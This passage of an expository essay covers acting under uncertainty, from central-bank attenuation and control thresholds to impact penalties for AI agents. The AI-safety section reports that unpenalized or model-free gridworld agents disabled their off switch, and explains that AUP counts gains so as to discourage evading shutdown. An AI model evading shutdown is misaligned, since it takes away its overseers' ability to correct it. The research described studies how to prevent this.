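The rules were tested on US monetary policy, with one policy instrument and 40 targets: inflation and unemployment in each of 20 quarters. The cautious rule made the central bank's response about 29% smaller than the plug-in rule did. In 10,000 simulated samples, the cautious rule had the lower loss 49.8% of the time. But the plug-in rule occasionally did very badly, so its average loss was higher by 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing. Avoiding this extra loss was worth as much to the bank as avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of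 0.47 percentage points for five years.

The results also assume that the estimates are right on average. If they could be even slightly biased, doing nothing becomes the only minimax choice again, even with one target and one instrument. The true effect might be smaller than the bias, and the estimate would then point in the wrong direction most of the time. The harm grows in proportion to the possible bias, so it is small when the possible bias is small. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prefer a noisy estimate with little bias to a precise one that may be biased.

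### Which cases to allow in

The most serious objection to worst-case rules is that they depend on which cases the agent considers possible. Suppose the doctor starts with a range of 0.5 to 1.5 and then adds one more possible value. Adding 0.2 raises the minimax dose from 10 units to 11.8, while adding −0.2 lowers it to zero. The evidence may barely distinguish the two values, and the doctor may think both very unlikely. The economist Lars Svensson raised this objection to robust monetary policy. Onatski and Stock's results support it, since the response to inflation they recommend ranges from near 1 to 6.42 depending on which errors the bank allows for.

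Barlevy answers that an agent without probabilities has no grounds for calling the worst case unlikely. The action that is best in the worst case is often nearly best in similar cases too, so the agent may not be preparing for just one remote event. These replies support using minimax once the set of cases is fixed, but they don't help to choose the set. In Bellman's hiker problem, the set was already fixed because the road had to be exactly one mile away.

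Data can help an agent draw the line by showing which models past observations clearly contradict, so that it leaves out only those. Values just inside and just outside the line would still be almost identical, as Barlevy admits. Another approach replaces the line with a penalty on each model that grows with its distance from the agent's best model. The agent must then decide how large the penalty should be.

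Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each case a degree of membership between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), instead of classing it as either possible or impossible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. For each action, the agent multiplies its regret in each case by that case's degree of membership. It then chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

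Suppose the doctor gives full membership to every θ between 0.5 and 1.5, and partial membership to −0.2. The doctor can raise or lower the dose without limit, so regret equals loss.

| Degree of membership of θ = −0.2 | Dose |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0 |

The dose now changes gradually, and a remote possibility of harm no longer determines it. But the doctor must still choose the degree of membership, which strongly affects the dose.

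Dominitz and Manski show that multiplying by membership works for regret but can fail for welfare. If welfare is positive in every case, multiplying it by a membership of zero makes an impossible case look like the worst one. Weighted minimax regret avoids this problem. It also satisfies their condition that if the agent's chosen action is best in some case, the agent should still choose an action that is best in that case after the case's membership rises.

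Sims suggested that even people who reject minimax as a rule can use it. They can calculate the minimax action, work out what probabilities would make it the best choice on average, and judge whether those probabilities are believable. For θ between 0.5 and 1.5, the minimax dose is 10 units, which is best on average if there are three weak responders for every strong one, as in the earlier example. A doctor might well believe that. For θ between −0.2 and 2.2, the minimax dose is zero, which would be best if the drug had no effect on average, for instance if eleven patients in twelve had a θ of −0.2 and the twelfth had a θ of 2.2. A doctor who has seen the drug work in most patients has good reason to reject both that belief and the zero dose.

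## Acting repeatedly: persistence, learning and waiting

A doctor who sees the same patient every month starts each visit with the gap the last dose left between the patient's condition and the target, and may know a little more about the drug each time. The doctor can also postpone a decision. Brainard's result covers a single decision with none of these features, each of which can make uncertainty a reason to do more.

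### Problems that carry over

Let x be the gap at the start of a month and u the action. The next month's gap is

x′ = Ax + Bu

B is the effect strength, called θ in the earlier examples. A is the persistence of the problem, or how much of the gap would remain next month if the agent did nothing. Without action, the gap stays the same if A is 1, halves if A is 0.5, and grows by half if A is 1.5. A negative u pushes the gap down. The agent minimizes the expected total of Qx² + Ru² over all future months, where Q and R are the objective weights on the gap and on the action. Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic regulator problem.

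Suppose A and B take new values every month, independently of each other and of the past. The agent knows their means and variances but can never predict the next draw. *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) notes that the economist Gregory Chow advocated this model for economic policy, where the random draws represent unpredictable changes in the economy's key multipliers.

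Because the costs are quadratic, the lowest expected total cost of starting from a gap of x is Kx² for some number K. The agent therefore chooses u to minimize Ru² + K·E[(Ax + Bu)²], and setting the slope to zero gives

u = −Gx, with G = K·E[AB] / (R + K·E[B²])

Putting this action back into the total cost gives an equation for K, which engineers call a Riccati equation:

K = Q + K·E[A²] − K²·E[AB]² / (R + K·E[B²])

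The total expected loss from a gap is this month's loss (Q), plus the expected loss from what the gap would become if left alone, minus the reduction from the best action. In the table, A and B each have a mean of 1, both weights are 1, and the starting gap is 10.

| Variance of A | Variance of B | Response per unit of gap (G) | Size of first action | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.618 | 6.2 | 162 |
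| 0 | 0.25 | 0.554 | 5.5 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | 6.9 | 226 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.618 | 6.2 | 272 |

An agent should do less than it would under certainty if it is unsure of its own effect, as in a single decision, and more if it is unsure how the problem will grow. In this example, the adjustments cancel exactly when growth (A) and effect (B) are equally uncertain. The agent then acts as if it were certain of both, but its expected loss is 68% higher than it would be under certainty.

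With a quadratic loss, uncertainty about persistence increases the expected loss from a leftover gap. If A is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability each month and nobody acts, the average gap stays at 10, but the average squared gap grows by a quarter every month, from 100 to about 931 after ten months, because a few patients have a long run of bad months. An agent can avoid much of this loss by removing more of the gap now.

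This reason to act applies only if the problem will continue after the next decision. The next table gives the best response when the agent has a fixed number of decisions left and the loss also includes the square of the final gap.

| Decisions left | A and B certain | B has variance 0.25 | A has variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.547 | 0.675 |
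| No end | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.693 |

When the agent has one decision left, uncertainty about A adds the same variance to the final gap whatever the agent does. Like random drift in blood pressure, it therefore doesn't change which action is best. With two decisions left, the agent can use the first to shrink the gap that the uncertain A will multiply at the next step.

The results also change if A and B move together. Suppose they are always equal, so that the drug works best in the months when the problem grows fastest. The best response rises to 0.677, and the expected cost from a gap of 10 falls from 272 to 168. The reason is the same as for the drug that works best where the gap is largest.

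### Uncertain persistence in monetary policy

Inflation also carries over from one period to the next, and central banks do not know how strongly. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank unsure of inflation's persistence may do best to respond to shocks more aggressively, because a strong response reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters made the best response weaker. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the finding about persistence to Roger Craine's 1979 work on a single-variable model and lists several later studies that confirmed it in more complex models.

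In practice an agent is usually unsure of both its own effect and the problem's persistence, so whether it should act more or less strongly depends on which uncertainty matters more. In the Australian model of *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, uncertainty about the economy's dynamics usually outweighed uncertainty about the policy's effect, which explains the stronger responses mentioned at the start. The increase was small compared with how conservative most central banks are in practice. The paper concluded that defenders of conservative policy need a better reason than Brainard's, not that such policy is wrong. It also warned that uncertainty about the policy's effect could matter more in a different model.

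Uncertainty about persistence also affects when to act. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) found, in a model of the euro area, that a central bank very unsure how wages, profits and prices will develop should make more of its interest-rate increases early. The paper describes this as insurance against inflation lasting longer than expected. Raising rates gradually would accept that risk to avoid a different one, that rates have unexpectedly strong effects.

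### The uncertainty threshold

Beyond a certain amount of uncertainty, no policy can keep the long-run cost finite. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed this for a system with one variable, like the one above. The reasoning takes one step. If the agent responds with u = −Gx, the expected squared gap is multiplied each month by E[(A − GB)²]. The lowest value that any choice of G can give this multiplier is

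m = E[A²] − E[AB]² / E[B²]

If m is 1 or more, even the best response cannot shrink the expected squared gap, so the losses add up without limit. The best response is E[AB]/E[B²], which is 0.8 in the running example, the same fraction of the gap as in Brainard's formula.

If A is certain to be 1, m stays below 1 however uncertain B is. So uncertainty about the agent's own effect does no harm in this respect when the problem does not grow by itself. If B is certain to be 1, however, the variance of A must stay below 1. At a variance of 0.81, the best response to a gap of 10 is to remove 9.1 of it at once, and the expected total cost is already about 1,005.

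In *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs*, Barratt and Boyd (2018) repeated the 1977 calculations by simulation for a problem that grows by 10% a step on average. The loss grew without bound once the variances became too large. According to the formula for m, the variance limit is 4.76 for B if A is certain, and 1 for A if B is certain. The limit for each falls as the variance of the other rises. For example, if B has a variance of 0.64, the limit for A is 0.53.

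Noisy measurement can be just as limiting. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) considers an agent that knows its own effect but sees only the product of the state and a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ². The paper gives a strategy that keeps the system stable as long as A² is less than 1 + 1/σ². For a problem that grows by 10% a step, this again allows a variance of up to 4.76.

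An agent past the threshold should still act. Suppose B is equally likely to be −1.2 or 3.2, which gives a variance of 4.84, one of the values Barratt and Boyd tried. Under the best rule, the expected squared gap grows by 0.3% a step, compared with 21% if the agent does nothing. In a typical long run, though, with about as many good steps as bad ones, the squared gap shrinks by about a third per step. The average grows only because of rare runs in which the drug backfires many times in a row. The threshold limits what the agent can guarantee on average under squared losses, and a person who cared less about rare disasters would find the same system manageable.

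Discounting, or giving less weight to later costs, can hide instability. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, Ku and colleagues' condition for a best long-run rule loosens from m < 1 to m < 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In the example where the gap grows by 10% a step, the variance of B could now be as high as 11.2. But if m lies between 1 and 1.11, the expected squared gap still grows forever under the best rule. The discounted cost is finite only because the weights on later costs shrink faster than the expected squared gap grows. Ku and colleagues conclude that anyone who discounts must check separately whether the system is stable.

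The same limit applies when engineers deliberately add noise to a model to get a more careful controller. *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) notes that the noise must be small enough to keep the cost finite, whether the noise represents real variation in the system or the designer's doubts about the model.

### Learning by acting

So far the agent could learn nothing, because A and B changed every month. But many unknowns are constant. *LQR for Systems with Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainties* (Cui and Braatz, 2026) studies the same kind of control problem with uncertain parameters that do not change over time. A constant unknown is more dangerous if the agent never learns it, because the errors at every step go in the same direction. If A is either always 0.5 or always 1.5 and nobody acts, the average squared gap after ten months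 is about 1,660 times its starting value, compared with 9.3 times if A changes every month. But an agent that observes its results can learn which value A has.

An agent has to act to learn how strong its effects are, and larger actions usually teach it more. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control around 1960, because each action both changes the system and gives information about it. The agent therefore has to weigh caution about the immediate result, which is a reason to take a smaller action, against how much more it could learn from a larger one.

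The doctor's example shows how the two combine. Suppose θ is a property of the drug, the same for everybody, and equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Blood pressure also drifts by between −10 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. After a dose of *a*, the two values of θ produce results *a* points apart. The doctor learns θ if only one of them could have produced the result, which happens with probability a/20, and otherwise learns nothing. The chance of learning θ is therefore 40% with a dose of 8 units, 10% with a dose of 2 units, and zero if the doctor leaves the dose unchanged.

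After the first patient, the doctor will treat *n* others at the same time, each with a gap of 10. If the doctor knows θ by then, the right dose closes each gap apart from the drift. If not, the best dose is still 8 units, and each patient has an additional expected loss of 20. Ignoring the drift, which adds the same loss in every case, the expected total is

(10 − a)² + 0.25a² + 20n(1 − a/20)

and the best first dose is a = 8 + 0.4n.

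| Later patients | Best dose for the first patient | Chance of learning θ | First patient's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 42% | 20.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 12 | 60% | 40 |

With few later patients, the best dose stays between the cautious dose of 8 units and the certainty-equivalent dose of 10. With more than five, uncertainty raises the best dose above 10. With ten, the best dose doubles the first patient's expected loss, so it is best only if the doctor is allowed to accept a worse expected outcome for one patient to improve the others'.

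#### A central bank that learns

In *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, Wieland (2003) calculated this balance for a central bank that cares only about keeping inflation on target. In the simplest version, the bank does not know how much a rise in unemployment lowers inflation. It updates its estimate each period, so it must decide how much current stability to give up for a better estimate. Wieland compared the certainty-equivalent rule with a cautionary rule, which follows Brainard and minimizes only the current period's expected loss, and an optimal rule, which also counts the future benefit of learning. The optimal rule has no formula, so he computed it numerically.

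The optimal rule always responded more strongly to inflation than the cautionary rule, but usually less strongly than the certainty-equivalent one, so learning usually removed only part of the attenuation. The extra response for the sake of learning was about the same size for moderate and large deviations from the target. When inflation is far off target, even a cautious bank moves interest rates a lot and learns from the result, so experimentation makes relatively little difference.

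When inflation was within about one percentage point of its target, however, the optimal rule was somewhat bolder than the certainty-equivalent one, because a cautionary bank would hardly act there and would learn very little. If the bank's estimate was also smaller than its standard error, under the optimal rule the bank acted even when inflation was exactly on target, deliberately pushing it off target to find out how its policy works.

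Wieland applied the rules to published estimates for the US economy. The table uses Jeffrey Fuhrer's estimates from 1995 and Staiger, Stock and Watson's from 2002. Its figures are differences in the expected unemployment rate, in percentage points.

| Inflation above target | Estimates | Certainty-equivalent minus optimal | Optimal minus cautionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Fuhrer | 0.51 | 0.62 |
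| 2 points | Staiger and others | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 points | Fuhrer | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 3 points | Staiger and others | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Wieland considers these differences economically significant, but they are small relative to the policies themselves. In both sets of estimates, one extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by only 0.28 points. To lower inflation by 2 points in one period, a bank would therefore need to raise unemployment about 7 points above its natural rate, the rate at which inflation holds steady. No real central bank would do this, because real central banks also care about unemployment. Wieland expects the pattern to hold for a bank with both goals, but not the exact numbers.

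Random shocks to demand reduce the bank's need to experiment, because they move unemployment without any action by the bank, and the bank can see from these movements how inflation reacts. The public's expectations also reduce this need. If people expect the bank to bring inflation back to target, their expectations help bring it back, so the best response is smaller under all three rules, and so is the part of it that serves learning.

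An agent that never experiments can remain ignorant indefinitely, because its uncertainty leads it to take small actions that teach it little. Wieland cites theoretical work in which agents stop learning before they reach the truth, and his own earlier work on how often wrong beliefs can sustain themselves after a change in the economy such as German reunification. Similarly, a doctor who keeps withholding a drug because it might do harm will never find out that way whether it does.

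Learning about an effect is valuable only if the agent will use what it learns. The agent can also learn from other sources, such as a trial on volunteers or other doctors' results. If this evidence will arrive soon, the agent may do better to wait for it than to experiment.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is useful when an action is hard to undo and the agent will soon know more. Suppose a town can drain a wetland to create farmland but can't restore it afterwards. Draining it now yields a gain of 5 in the first period. After that, there is an equal chance that the land yields 10, because the wetland was unimportant, or −12, because the wetland had been protecting the town from floods. If the town waits, it gives up the 5 but finds out whether the wetland protects it from floods before deciding.

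| What the town does | First period | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains now | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Waits and learns | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Waits without learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drains now, learns, and could restore the wetland | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A town that waits and learns will drain the wetland only in the good case, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Without learning, draining later would be worth −1 on average, so the town would leave the wetland alone and get nothing. Waiting is the best choice only because draining is irreversible and the town will learn which case it is in. If the town could restore the wetland, it should drain it at once and restore it if draining proved to be a mistake.

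The town can prefer waiting without disliking risk, and its payoffs are linear. If the later yield were certain to be −1, the town would drain now and gain 4 in total, so only uncertainty can justify the conservative choice of waiting. More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. If the later yield is equally likely to be 20 or −22, its mean is still −1 and draining now is still worth 4, but waiting is worth 10.

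Economists established this result in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. It shows that even a risk-neutral planner should count the loss of future choices against development. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) shows that an agent that replaces every unknown with its expected value will take irreversible actions too often. Certainty equivalence fails here because the agent overlooks the chance to respond to new information, which is a different reason than in Brainard's model. Some impact penalties for AI agents build on the same concern by penalizing the loss of options.

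Whether the town should wait depends on how much it would lose by delaying and how reliable the study of flood risk is. It should drain now if doing so would yield more than 6 in the first period, or if the study isn't reliable enough. Suppose the study gives the correct answer with probability *p* in both cases, and the town drains only after a favorable result. Waiting is then worth 11p − 6, which exceeds 4 only if *p* is above about 91%. An agent that delays in the hope of learning something therefore needs good reason to expect that the information will arrive and be good enough to change its decision.

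#### When the window closes

Doing nothing is sometimes the choice that an agent cannot reverse. Suppose a treatment works only if it begins this week. Starting it causes the patient discomfort valued at −4. Continuing it over the following months is worth either 10 or −12, with equal probability, but the first week will show which, and the doctor can then stop it.

Starting is worth −4 plus half of 10, or 1, while not starting is worth 0. If the later effect were certain to be −1, the doctor would not start, because starting would lose 4 even with the option to stop. Uncertainty now favors acting, since the doctor can stop the treatment if it proves harmful but, having chosen not to start, cannot go back and get the benefit if it would have worked. If the doctor couldn't stop the treatment, starting would be worth −5.

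In both situations, the agent should choose the option it can still change after it learns more. This is a reason to do less only when doing less keeps more options open. In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent on the wrong clean technology can't be recovered. The prospect of better information is therefore a reason to cut emissions more now if the lasting carbon dioxide matters more, and less if the lost money does.

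Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general test for how the prospect of better information should affect what an agent does now. It resembles the earlier test for the effect of a riskier θ, but uses the relationship between the marginal payoff of acting now and the agent's later beliefs. Expecting better information is a reason to do more now if the marginal payoff is convex in those beliefs, and to do less if it is concave.

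### When others expect caution

People, unlike the wetland, often react to what they expect an agent to do. Wieland mentions a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy in which a central bank tries to stimulate investment with a small cut in interest rates. Investors conclude that further cuts will follow and wait for them, so the small cut may achieve nothing.

Expectations can also undo caution that comes from uncertainty about effects. This causes the cautiousness bias that Dupraz and colleagues found, in which a cautious central bank ends up acting as strongly as a certain one but with inflation further from its target. The size of the bias depends on how many people foresee the shock. In a simplified version of their model, suppose again that a shock adds 10 points to inflation and the bank offsets 80% of any gap it faces. People who foresee the shock expect the inflation that will remain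 after the bank acts, and everyone else expects inflation to be on target.

| Share of the public that foresees the shock | Gap the bank faces | Amount it offsets | Inflation left above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Half | 11.1 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| All | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The table shows roughly how the bias develops over time. Dupraz and colleagues study a version in which news spreads slowly through the public. The bank can respond less strongly at first, but it has to do more as more people realize that inflation will stay off target, until it is acting as strongly as if it had never tried to be cautious. In another version, firms consider future inflation when they set prices. They expect the bank's caution immediately, so the bank must respond more strongly from the beginning.

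The bank has this problem because it takes the public's expectations as given each time it decides, which economists call acting under discretion. A bank that could commit in advance would promise to respond fully to any shock the public foresees, and would weaken only its response to surprises. Its interest rates would be the same as under discretion, but foreseen shocks would no longer push average inflation off target.

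Economists already knew of a similar problem, the inflation bias, in which a central bank that tries to raise output above its normal level produces only higher inflation. That bias disappears if the bank stops trying to do so. The cautiousness bias affects even a bank whose only goal is to control inflation, because it comes from the bank's reluctance to take actions whose effects are uncertain.

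The model assumes that the bank's uncertainty never shrinks, which Dupraz and colleagues justify by supposing that the economy changes as fast as the bank can learn about it. If the bank did become less uncertain over time, it would attenuate less and the bias would shrink. To keep the equations standard, they also assume that the public knows the true strength of the bank's policy.

Caution may even lead the bank to use tools it understands less well. Demand depends on the real interest rate, the nominal rate minus expected inflation. If a shock lowers inflation and the public expects the bank to respond weakly, expected inflation falls, and the bank must cut the nominal rate further to reach the same real rate. It may then hit the lower limit on nominal rates, which it would have avoided by responding fully from the start. To stimulate demand further, it has to use measures such as large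 asset purchases, whose effects are probably more uncertain than those of ordinary rate cuts.

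## Impact penalties as a substitute for knowing one's effects

Because a designer can't list everything a robot might damage, the robot's objective leaves out most of its effects. An impact penalty is a term in the objective that charges the agent for changing the world relative to a baseline, whatever the change is. At each step the agent receives

r − λ·d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s has moved from s′, and λ is the penalty weight.

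Two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* show how λ separates intended from unintended changes. A robot crossing a room saves only a little time by walking into a vase, so a moderate λ is enough to make it go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop the robot from making the omelette, however much people wanted it.

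### Two ways to measure change

A simple measure of change is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after the first broken vase the next hundred cost nothing. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it needs to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, smaller if y is far away, and zero if it can never get there. The penalty is

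d(s, s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most that the agent can expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

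R(a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅)

where R(a) is the task reward. Dividing by ΣQᵢ(∅) keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. The auxiliary goals can be random, because Turner and colleagues expect that an agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals usually also stays able to achieve the one its designers should have given it. A broken machine in a factory, for example, gets in the way of almost anything anyone might want to make there.

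Suppose a robot gets a task reward of 1 for reaching a door by walking straight through a vase, or 0.9 for going around it. Its two auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to recharge at a socket near the door.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable: flowers | Attainable: recharging | Sum of changes | Total with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go around | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 |
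| Go straight | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 0.6 |

If the robot does nothing, the attainable values add up to 10, so going straight has a penalty of 0.5 × 8/10, or 0.4. The robot goes around the vase if λ is between 0.17 and 4.5, breaks it if λ is smaller, and never moves if λ is larger.

AUP also penalizes the robot for getting closer to the socket, which is a gain. If only losses counted, as in relative reachability, the two changes would be 1 and 6 instead of 2 and 8. Turner and colleagues count gains to discourage agents from evading shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, the baseline of doing nothing leaves it with no abilities. Evading them is then a gain, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage.

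### What the experiments found

Most of the experimental evidence described here dates from 2019 and 2020 and comes from very small simulated worlds, such as gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares on a grid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* combined different measures of change with the three baselines described earlier. In one grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. In another grid, a dish of sushi was moving toward a customer. Under the starting state baseline, agents with either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. With the stepwise inaction baseline, agents using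 either measure avoided both faults.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids, using 30 random auxiliary goals. Depending on the grid, the agent could push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a worker. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each grid.

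| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, starting state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

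Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the result supports these design choices more than it supports using goals instead of states. The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled its off switch because the consequences came too late to appear in its penalty. Surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary goals prevented the side effects in the crate test.

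The most demanding test used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for creating or removing cells of certain colors. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the side effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them. Each AUP agent had a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network trained to compress the screen into one number. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

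| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty that counted how many cells differed from the start. It prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where cells change by themselves, the agent wandered around, usually without earning any reward, so this penalty works only in environments that don't change on their own. The main results come from the levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO.

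*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) used the crate and person grids again to test whether AUP keeps an agent useful for other goals. Each agent acted for 10 steps and then received a new goal. Over 1,000 random goals, AUP did better than an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in the crate grid, but only 49% of the time in the person grid. When the new goal was to do the original task without the side effect, AUP did better by 472 points in one grid and 495 in the other. When the goal was the exact opposite, it did worse by only 2 and 20 points. At least in these two grids, AUP protected against large losses while giving up little, but it helped with most goals only in the crate grid.

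### How a penalty differs from uncertainty about effects

Brainard's variance term acts like an impact penalty of λa², where a is the size of the action. But the variance term shrinks as the doctor learns how strong the effects are, while λ stays fixed at the value the designer chose.

Suppose a designer sets λ at 0.25 and the agent treats θ as certain to be 1. The agent then always adds 8 units. The table compares this dose with the best one, counting only the blood pressure loss.

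| Standard deviation of θ | Best dose | Expected loss at the best dose | Expected loss at 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 9.41 | 5.88 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 68 |

The fixed penalty is right only when the agent's uncertainty about the strength of its effects has a standard deviation of 0.5. It leaves the agent too cautious once it has learned what its actions do, and not cautious enough in unfamiliar surroundings. If the agent can estimate its own uncertainty, such a penalty is therefore a poor substitute for that estimate.

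The variance term has a worse gap, however, because it doesn't penalize effects the agent is certain of. If a robot is certain that its path leads through the vase, the variance term gives it no reason to go around, but the impact penalty does. Keeping λ fixed makes sense for harms that the objective leaves out, because those don't disappear when the agent gets better at predicting.

#### Penalties on an uncertain effect

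An agent can also be unsure how large its side effects are. Let θ now be the strength of the side effect, with its usual mean μ and variance σ², and suppose the agent knows that each unit of action closes exactly one point of the gap. The expected penalty depends on whether the designer squares the side effect or takes its absolute value:

E[(θa)²] = (μ² + σ²)a²

E|θa| = μ|a|, if θ is never negative

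Uncertainty raises the squared penalty, but it doesn't change the absolute penalty as long as the agent knows the sign of θ. The next table shows the best action under two penalties, both of which make 8 units the best action when the agent knows θ exactly.

| Possible values of θ | Best action with 0.25(θa)² | Best action with 4\|θa\| |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 7.6 | 8 |
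| −0.5 or 2.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

In the last row, the effects no longer have a known sign, so the average of |θ| rises to 1.5 although the mean of θ is still 1.

AUP averages over outcomes before taking absolute values, because each Qᵢ is already an expected value. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise or lower the attainable value of an auxiliary goal by 3. The average change is zero, so AUP doesn't penalize the action. A penalty on losses, applied after the outcome is known, would be 3 half the time and zero otherwise, or 1.5 on average. A designer who wants uncertain side effects to count for more should therefore measure the change in each outcome before averaging, and preferably square it.

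### Deriving the penalty from an unknown goal

Relative reachability and AUP started as plausible formulas. Later papers found that uncertainty about what people will want next would make such a penalty the right choice.

#### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent will receive a second, unknown task in the same world when it finishes the first. Breaking the vase then matters because a later task may require the vase. The agent gets an extra reward for states from which it could do well on many possible tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. If the agent needs n steps to reach the goal, the task is worth γⁿ.

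This reward alone gives the agent a reason to take food away from people, because it can no longer do tasks that involve the food once they have eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent receives the reward only when both agents would have reached the goal, so the task is worth γ raised to the larger of their two step counts.

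For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the baseline agent would need 2 steps and the real one 5. The task is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, instead of the 0.81 it would be worth if the real agent also needed 2. The difference, 0.22, equals the relative reachability penalty. If the real agent needed only one step, the task would still be worth 0.81, so the agent gains nothing by being closer than the baseline. If someone eats the food in the baseline case, the task is worth zero whatever the real agent does, so it has no reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic worlds, where every action has one definite result.

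They compared this reward with one for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Trapping the box | Trapping boxes, with two coins to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
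| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for returning to the start fails when the task makes returning impossible, as collecting a coin does, because further side effects then lose the agent no reward. The full method needed too much memory for a grid with three coins. A neural network that estimated the same values could handle that grid, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without any extra reward.

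#### Waiting for a correction

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know its true goal but will learn it later. At each step there is a probability *p* that its designer reveals the goal, after which the agent pursues it as well as it can. Until then, it can only use the average of the goals it thinks possible. They prove that the best plan maximizes

average reward of the current state − p/(1 − p) × (expected loss of future value compared with the baseline)

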